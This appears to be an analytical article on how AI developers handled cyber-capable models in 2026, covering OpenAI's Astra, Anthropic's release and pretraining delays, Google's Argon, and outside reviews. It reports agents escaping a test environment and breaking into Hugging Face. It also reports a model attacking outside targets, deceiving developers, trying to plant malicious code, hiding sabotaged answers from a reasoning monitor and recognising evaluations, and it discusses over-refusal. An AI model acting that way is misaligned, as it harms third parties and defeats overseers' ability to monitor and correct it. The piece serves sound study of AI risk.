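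Moussouris objected in July that most of the organisations that need help would never qualify for Mythos. Opening a tier to individuals on ordinary paid plans partly answers this objection, but it does less for a small hospital or water company with no security staff. Such an organisation is unlikely to apply, and it can't yet buy a security product built on this access because Anthropic has not started reviewing applications for those products. It could instead hire a security firm that is approved to use the model on customers' systems.

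Everyone else can still use Anthropic's public models to review code, fix known flaws and look for flaws in their own source code. Users have to follow the ownership limit themselves, since a classifier can't tell who owns a file. Anthropic also warns that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis, though in July it had listed taking malware apart to study it among the benign uses that Fable 5 should allow.

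## August and September 2026: a stronger model trained to refuse more

Anthropic kept most of Fable 5's hacking ability from the public with classifiers outside the model. OpenAI had classifiers too, but when its next model, Astra, turned out to be much better at hacking, the company put more of its effort into training the model itself to refuse. OpenAI also had to deal with the danger of models hacking without a malicious user, because its models had just broken into another company's systems.

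### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on difficult problems from ExploitGym, in which a model turns known software flaws into working exploits. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping in this way. The agents had built their own message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

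Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. But hacking tests often run without those safeguards, so a model can be more dangerous during testing than after release.

### A threshold that applies before release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version from April 2025, treats its two highest ratings differently. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can do either of these things:

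- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them, without human help
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection for the weights.

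By then, OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

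OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but it later said that the two-week pause followed the break-in and was meant to make the training systems more secure. The break-in therefore seems to have caused that pause, while the finding about Astra led to tighter rules for that model. Sam Altman gave a broader reason in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

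OpenAI also began rewriting its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the framework dated from 2023 and that models were now approaching or reaching the thresholds it described. OpenAI said the new version would cover training as well as release, but did not say when it would be ready.

Some of the new rules took effect immediately. OpenAI had monitored the training and internal use it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model used tools. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity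 it covers.

The company also began to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. The old framework based safeguards mainly on what a model could do. Under the new approach, a training run may also have to wait for evidence about how the model behaves.

### How strong the evidence for Critical was

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical threshold. The company had already restarted the large training run, and it released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

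Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test based on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI gave the model five attempts at each flaw and awarded full marks if any attempt let it run arbitrary code, so this score isn't comparable with the averages that Anthropic published for its Claude models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the perfect score may be inflated because Astra had learned about old flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a newer version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra's best score on it was 31.5%. Astra also found two flaws that it can't have remembered, because nobody had reported them, and used them in its exploits.

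OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, both widely used and well defended. They supervised it but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of the protections in a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual defences, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On the operating system, it got from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours.

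The definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI described only two such attacks in detail. Irregular, the outside security lab, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's successes used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The evidence for a large advance is very strong, but the case that Astra fully met the definition depends partly on OpenAI's judgement and on details it kept secret to protect unpatched systems.

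### More resistance to jailbreaks

Astra refused 91.5% of the attempts in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak test, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0%. OpenAI ran both models without their outer safeguards, so the difference comes from the models themselves. The 95% intervals are roughly 88 to 94 and 54 to 64, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The test favoured Astra, because OpenAI used attacks designed to get past its earlier models. Half the attacks came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to recognise familiar attacks, although the published score combines both halves.

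Astra accepted 8.5% of harmful requests, about a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's 41%. If the share of harmful requests that succeed equals a model's ability multiplied by the share it accepts, successful requests become rarer only if ability grows less than about fivefold. On Irregular's 226 challenges, ability grew by a factor of 2.5, so the estimated share that succeed falls from 6% to 3%. On OpenAI's test of breaking out of restricted software environments, Astra beat 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol beat one, so the estimate rises from 2% to 4%.

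These estimates are very rough, because the jailbreak prompts did not ask for those particular tasks and 22 targets is a small sample. The estimates also leave out the classifiers, which an attacker on the public product would have to get past. Four outside companies attacked the full system before release, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria.

Astra scored slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on cyber requests based on real chats, with an average safety score of 0.970 out of 1 compared with Sol's 0.983. On OpenAI's more realistic tests of agents, Astra scored higher, at 0.997 compared with 0.985. So the extra training helped most against deliberate tricks and in work with tools.

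### Staying within the task

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat what happened at Hugging Face. For the hardest ExploitGym problems, it planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. Stealing that copy was much easier than solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to steal it in about 56% of tests and Astra in none.

Astra solved only 1.3% of the problems and almost always left the planted answer alone when it failed, so its good behaviour was not simply a result of being able to solve them honestly. OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks but had not trained Astra on traps of this kind. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that the training carried over to a new situation.

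A test by AISI shows that the training to refuse more did not carry over to every situation. AISI had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models in its own hacking exercises, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It then simulated a similar situation for Astra, with a hard exercise, a series of failed attempts and an internet connection that seemed to be on by accident.

Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. Among other things, it invented identities to deceive software developers and tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. It evidently followed a stated limit much better than one it had to infer, since it attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs when the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access.

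Astra's behaviour outside a test is hard to predict. Astra often reasoned that AISI's environment might be simulated, and AISI couldn't tell how much this affected the model's actions. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had the same problem. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. Apollo therefore didn't consider the low rates of misbehaviour it saw to be substantial evidence of good or bad alignment.

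OpenAI also found that Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which developers read to check what a model is doing. In one experiment, OpenAI told both models to do badly on the WMDP questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read their reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

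OpenAI had instructed the models to underperform, so the experiment doesn't show that Astra does so by choice. But it weakens any future claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a low score is little evidence of inability if the model may be underperforming and nobody can tell.

### What the comparison can establish

Astra is better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol and harder to trick into it, so a developer can improve a model's abilities and its refusals at the same time. But OpenAI changed a great deal between the two models, including the pretraining data and the way it graded answers during reinforcement learning. As a result, nobody outside the company can tell whether the added refusal training made Astra less capable than it would otherwise have been.

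Finding out would require OpenAI to publish hacking scores for a version of Astra without that training. OpenAI made a helpful-only version but reported only its biology scores. On predicting which animal cells a coronavirus can enter, that version scored 0.45 and the ordinary model 0.42. On predicting how mutations change a protein, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary model 0.40. The refusals made no consistent difference on these two tasks, but neither task has much to do with hacking.

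Two cheaper models that OpenAI released on 22 September, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, provide a more useful comparison:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreaks refused (%) | 59.0 | 87.5 | 79.8 | 91.5 |
| Safety score on cyber chats (0 to 1) | 0.983 | 0.951 | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| Finding flaws in JavaScript engines (%) | 79.1 | 34.2 | 66.3 | 85.4 |
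| Breaking out of restricted software (of 22) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

OpenAI judged GPT-6 Sol to be about as good at hacking as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the newer model refused 21 percentage points more of the jailbreaks. Refusals can evidently improve a lot without a similar change in ability. The two models aren't exactly equal at hacking, because GPT-5.6 Sol reached higher top scores on some tests by writing much longer answers.

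Within the GPT-6 family, more capable models don't consistently refuse more or less. Luna is the weakest of the three at finding flaws but refused more jailbreaks than GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI suspects that some of Luna's high safety scores reflect a general tendency to refuse, even when a request is legitimate. All three models also did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on ordinary cyber chats, so a model can become harder to trick but slightly less careful with plain requests.

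### A model trained to refuse less

Three days after the announcement about Astra, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, its retrained version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* pointed out that the same framework allowed both decisions, because it governs how capable a model is, not who can use it. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High but below Critical.

GPT-5.6-Cyber is better evidence about independence than Astra because OpenAI built it directly on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it is compared with. It completed 95% of the advanced hacking requests that Sol nearly always refused. The earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained that it still refused too often.

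The effect on ability was much smaller and went in both directions. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym and on judging how serious a new flaw was. It did worse on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributed to its shorter, less detailed reports. It also did worse on ExploitBench with the standard limit of 300 steps, though the gap narrowed when both models had 600. The retraining also aimed to improve the model's skill, but its ability stayed in much the same range while its refusals of these requests almost disappeared.

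Vetted users reach these models through Daybreak, which has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives them OpenAI's general models with fewer outer safeguards, and Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber. The system card for Astra shows how much difference Blue makes to the share of requests that each model completes:

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue (%) | Astra, standard (%) | Astra, Blue (%) |
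|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code demonstrating that a flaw is exploitable | 5 | 90 | 2.4 | 92 |
| Simulated attacks to test defences | 8 | 66 | 7.4 | 76.9 |
| Advanced hacking | 1.5 | 2.0 | not given | 3.5 |

With Blue, both models also completed all the requests to find, analyse and patch flaws. Nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance to requests for demonstration code therefore came from safeguards outside the weights, which OpenAI can lift for one customer. Both models still refused nearly all requests for advanced hacking, so OpenAI has in effect put the limit on this more dangerous work in the weights.

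OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, stricter limit, which covers most dual-use requests, and applies it to accounts it considers risky. The same weights can therefore produce different refusals for different people. Approved Daybreak users can turn on reduced refusals for a single request, according to an OpenAI help page.

OpenAI required individual Daybreak members to use hardware security keys from 1 September to protect these accounts. It also acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk, both from misuse and from the models' own unauthorised actions, and urged customers to run them in isolated environments.

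### Interruptions to legitimate work

OpenAI warned before the release that Astra's safeguards would cause "more friction than we ultimately intend". At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and Daybreak Blue members would get access later. For everyone else, the safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. OpenAI expected some interruptions to affect long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to hacking.

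Part of the reason was a new monitor that checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review what happened and continue. If it intervenes in a task that customers run through their own software, the task stops.

The published figures on over-refusal are mixed. OpenAI found that Astra refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol across sensitive subjects, and handled harmful ones more safely. In OpenAI's biology test, however, Astra refused harmless requests slightly more often than Sol. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested both models with safeguards on. Astra answered 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol, and refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should, compared with 66.2%.

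None of these figures covers the new monitor's false alarms. An over-refusal test usually records whether a model answers a short harmless request, but the monitor can stop a task hours after the model has agreed to do it. A programmer could lose an afternoon's work to a false alarm, and the refusal rate would not include it.

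## September to December 2026: deciding to withhold or delay under uncertainty

OpenAI released Astra to the public in early September, with safeguards that it expected would interrupt legitimate work. On 30 September Google released its own strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the restriction was meant to prevent misuse by hackers. Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wrote that releasing abilities like Argon's safely "requires a phased approach".

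Google had designed Argon to refuse requests that could help with cyberattacks, and monitored its reasoning for signs that the model was going beyond what users intended. Google also gave the US government early access and said it would collect testers' feedback before a wider release. The vetted experts got a less restricted version. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported that they got access through the Fairwind Program.

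The restriction lasted 13 days. On 13 October Google gave access to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon*. OpenAI had staged the release of GPT-2 over nine months.

### Three delays at Anthropic

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) described three delays at Anthropic, the company Amodei runs. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. It had also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. And it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. It may extend this delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

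The six-week delay applies only to pretraining. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) applied it to the latest model's release, although it also quoted Amodei tying the release pause to the classifiers. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) also conflated the two delays. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported the training delay correctly.

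The three delays guard against different dangers. A release pause keeps outsiders from misusing a model that already exists, but it doesn't stop staff from using the model or thieves from stealing it. Limits on internal use reduce the damage the model might do inside the company. Only the pretraining delay postpones the creation of the more capable model. Anthropic could evidently raise its models' capability faster than it could bring its safeguards up to its own standard, so it slowed capability development.

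Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the pretraining delay. Nolan reported rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, but the company had not confirmed them and some experts thought them overblown.

Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were only a cover, someone would blow the whistle.

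Even a genuine pause may delay dangerous abilities very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated a median delay of two or three days, because research continues during the pause, though he thought his group's model slightly underestimated the effect. He expected a longer delay from another of Amodei's steps, a trial rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. If Anthropic kept to that rule throughout a period of rapid progress, Lifland's model predicts that AI would become able to fully automate AI research about two weeks later than it otherwise would.

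These forecasts estimate only how much the delays slow capability progress. The six weeks could still be worthwhile if they lead to better security or alignment. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Those transfers may matter more than the dates because they change how much effort goes into capability and how much into safety and security after January.

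### When nobody can rule out the danger

Several of these decisions rest on the idea that a developer should act before it has proof. Anthropic used it when it put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, and OpenAI used it when it tightened security around Astra. The idea makes sense because a needless delay is easier to correct than a dangerous release. A company that waited needlessly can release its model the following month, but one that released a dangerous model can't recall the exploits people have already written with it, even if it hosts the model and can switch it off.

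A developer's statement that "we cannot rule it out" reflects the limits of its tests as much as the model itself. The best models now score near the maximum on many hacking tests, and some can tell when they are probably being evaluated. Developers can therefore rarely rule out anything about a new model, and a rule requiring certainty would stop nearly every release.

How sensible the rule is therefore depends on how much harmless use the response prevents. The narrow ASL-3 safeguards have little effect on ordinary users, whereas withholding a whole coding model takes away its harmless uses too. Uncertainty can justify a short delay or a narrow block more easily than an indefinite ban, unless the possible harm is so large that even a small chance of it outweighs all the model's benefits.

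### What attackers and defenders already have

A developer can also ask how much a release would add to what attackers can already get. OpenAI made this comparison before publishing gpt-oss, and Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks starts with the same comparison. When Google withheld Argon, the public could already use two of the strongest hacking models, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which weakens the case for withholding another.

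But those models came with safeguards. An attacker can use only the help that gets past them, or help from open models that have no working safeguards. If Astra refuses to write an exploit and an equally capable new model writes it, the new model has still added to the help available to attackers. A developer should therefore compare complete systems, safeguards included, which requires knowing how well its rivals' safeguards work.

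Google offered some evidence that Argon's ability was new. It said that early testers had used Argon to find a flaw in software used by hospitals around the world, which exposed sensitive personal information and which other advanced models had missed. But this is only one flaw, and the other models may have had less time or worse instructions. The example also supports both sides of the argument over withholding Argon, because an attacker with access could have found the flaw first, but the testers might not have found it at all without access.

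The comparison with existing tools applies to defenders as well. If public models can already do nine-tenths of what a new one can, withholding it takes little from either attackers or defenders, but if the new model is far ahead, both lose a lot. The comparison therefore indicates how much is at stake, but the right decision depends on whether defenders can turn the model's findings into fixes sooner than attackers can turn them into attacks.

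This is why companies give defenders a head start. Argon's testers had less than two weeks before the public release, which may be enough to find a flaw but is often too short to fix it, send out the patch and get hospitals to install it. Most of the flaws Mythos Preview found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model. But Google's defenders kept some advantage after 13 October. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists the Fairwind Program under trusted access, so vetted users could have fewer restrictions than the public even after everyone had the model.

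Even without access to Argon, a hospital can benefit from a patch that a vetted tester's discovery made possible. But it needs access to check its own network's setup or to analyse an attack, as Hugging Face did in July. Withholding a model leaves every unvetted defender without help on these tasks.

Anthropic's pause in general releases involved a related choice. It could presumably have released the models with its existing classifiers set to block more requests, as it did with Opus 5.5. Programmers would then have had the new models sooner, but more of their harmless requests would have been blocked. Waiting for better classifiers delays access for everyone but may spare defenders a longer period of needless refusals. The better choice depends on how quickly the classifiers improve, and Anthropic tied the end of the pause to their quality rather than to a date.

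### The fear that a less careful rival will go first

Amodei rejects stopping AI development altogether, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He writes that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A company that waits too long could lose its lead to one that takes fewer precautions.

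Anthropic's rules already reflected the worry that if only the careful companies stop, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development. The Responsible Scaling Policy it adopted in February 2026 dropped the unconditional promise of 2023 to pause training whenever the required safeguards were missing. The new version commits Anthropic to holding back a dangerous model mainly when the company has a significant lead, and it separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks all developers should do.

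Anthropic's August risk assessment, *Risk Report* (2026), follows the same logic. One section, which the AI blogger Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*, covers the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company. Such benefits need careful handling in a risk assessment, because a company that believes the world is safer with it in the lead will always have a reason to continue. However, Anthropic delayed its next model in November even though, by Amodei's account, its rivals were close behind. The delay arguably went further than the policy required.

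RogerDearnaley, another commenter on the post about the pretraining delay, imagined a company that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it moves quickly and 60% if a rival does. He concluded that stopping alone would be a bad bet. Suppose the company has an even chance of getting there first, which makes the overall chance of a good outcome 70%, and a delay lowers its chance of being first to 40%. The delay then breaks even if the work done during it raises the company's own odds of a good outcome from 80% to 85%. A permanent halt would lower the overall chance to 60%, since the rival would certainly get there first, but a short delay could easily break even or do better.

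The numbers leave out any response from rivals, but Amodei expects rivals to respond. In his "Race to the Top", good practices at one company attract staff and customers, and competitors then copy those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company at the front also draws others into racing on capability, and that Anthropic's own standard of safety is "still woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that setting an example works to some extent from second place.

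The events of these months give Amodei's view some support. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer, and Google held back Argon in September, so at least two close competitors were willing to lose time. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delays, 11 days after trading began. Investors evidently didn't see six weeks of delay as a disaster, though they may have taken the essay as a sign that the next model was very powerful, or have reacted to something else.

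Lifland accepts that China could catch up, but he would still pause AI research as soon as possible, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead. He would use the pause to show China that the US is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but Lifland thinks the essay puts too little emphasis on it. They disagree mostly about how long the safety work will take, and nobody has good evidence on that.

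### An invented release decision

An example with invented numbers shows how these arguments fit together. A developer has a new model and believes there is a 20% chance that it is over the threshold for dangerous hacking ability. If it is, there is a 5% chance that the safeguards fail after release. A failure would do 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm from releasing now is

0.20 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 10

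If a delay costs 6 units in lost benefits and avoids the harm entirely, waiting is better. If the developer already has stronger safeguards that halve the failure rate to 2.5%, the expected harm falls to 5 and release is better. A fairly small change in any one input can reverse the decision:

| Input | Value in the example | Value at which waiting and releasing are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the model is over the threshold | 20% | 12% |
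| Chance the safeguards then fail | 5% | 3% |
| Harm if they fail | 1,000 | 600 |
| Cost of delay | 6 | 10 |

No developer can estimate the first three that precisely. If one expert put the chance that the model is over the threshold at 5% and another put it at 50%, they would get expected harms of 2.5 and 25 and give opposite advice. The harm is probably the least certain input, because no one has seen the worst attack such a model could enable. A reasonable estimate of it could be ten times too high or too low.

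The failure rate is nearly as hard to estimate, even though developers test for it. If 100 skilled attempts to get past the safeguards all fail, the success rate per attempt could still be as high as 3%, by the usual 95% standard. Even if it were 0.1%, a thousand independent attempts after release would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. The 5% in the example has to cover everyone who will ever attack the model, and no test before release includes nearly that many attackers.

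The example also assumes that waiting removes the danger permanently, whereas Anthropic's release pause was meant to end once the classifiers were better. If a delay halves the failure rate and the developer then releases the model, the total loss is 11 (6 from the delay and 5 in remaining expected harm), which is worse than releasing at once. If the delay only lowers the failure rate, it has to bring that rate below 2% to be worthwhile. But if it halves the failure rate and defenders also use the time to fix flaws, halving the harm a failure would do, the total falls to 8.5 and waiting is better than releasing at once.

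The calculation also depends on what rivals release. If attackers would do half of the harm anyway with another company's model, withholding this one prevents only 5 units, which is less than the loss from the delay. A developer could then release a dangerous model because others are about to release theirs, and the others could reason the same way. Each would be right that its own release adds little harm, but together the releases would cause the full harm.

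The company deciding whether to release a model loses revenue when it waits, but strangers suffer most of the damage when safeguards fail. The formula also counts only harm after release, so it would assign zero expected harm to a model that is never released, even though the break-in at Hugging Face involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

### How much the safety evidence can bear

For Anthropic's models, most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. According to the forum post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, the company's 186-page August risk report examines three ways its models might contribute to a catastrophe: misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Hacking by malicious users is not one of them. On misalignment, the report argues that Anthropic's models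 are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also lists reasons this could be wrong, for example that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

The testing group METR reviewed the misalignment argument in October. In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities rather than to alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's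 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If the models were safe mainly because they weren't capable enough to do great damage, they will be safe only until they become more capable. A strict rule against releasing any model until its developer could rule out the danger would also have blocked these models, which METR thought were probably low-risk.

The review was fairly light, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact the text. It removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

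METR had much more access for two assessments that it published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 by the time the review came out, so a careful outside review can evidently take longer than the gap between model releases.

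The second, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as ABC News reported. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic replied that it had meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement of evidence they can't see, and METR itself considered some of that evidence open to several interpretations.

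*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that such models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Sources also described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

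The anonymous account is hard to weigh because worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones, and the article gives no test results. But part of it fits what OpenAI published about Astra, which could hide deliberate mistakes from a monitor that read its reasoning. People inside the companies have also seen models that outsiders can't test.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The first point is a good answer to employees who would reserve the strongest models for internal use. That policy would prevent misuse by customers, but the models could still break out of a test, or help build more capable successors before anyone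 understood them.

### Outside checks on the companies

In his essay, Amodei asks for laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. He also wants the government to be able to block releases and internal training. Lifland supports all of this but expects disputed judgement calls because the science of assessing the risks is immature.

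The White House has so far relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September, the day before Google announced Argon, technology executives signed its Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) and pledged to police the risks of their own systems. Amodei writes that the accord also advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. CyberScoop reported that those evaluators include METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

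In September, Cotra (2026) worried in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people were talking about auditing AI companies before the science was ready. She wrote that there was no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment tests might only mean that training had taught the model to do well on them. An auditor can confirm that a company ran its tests and followed its own rules, but an audit can't establish whether those tests would detect a dangerous model. That is a scientific question, and Anthropic has to judge its own progress on it in January, when it decides whether to begin pretraining.
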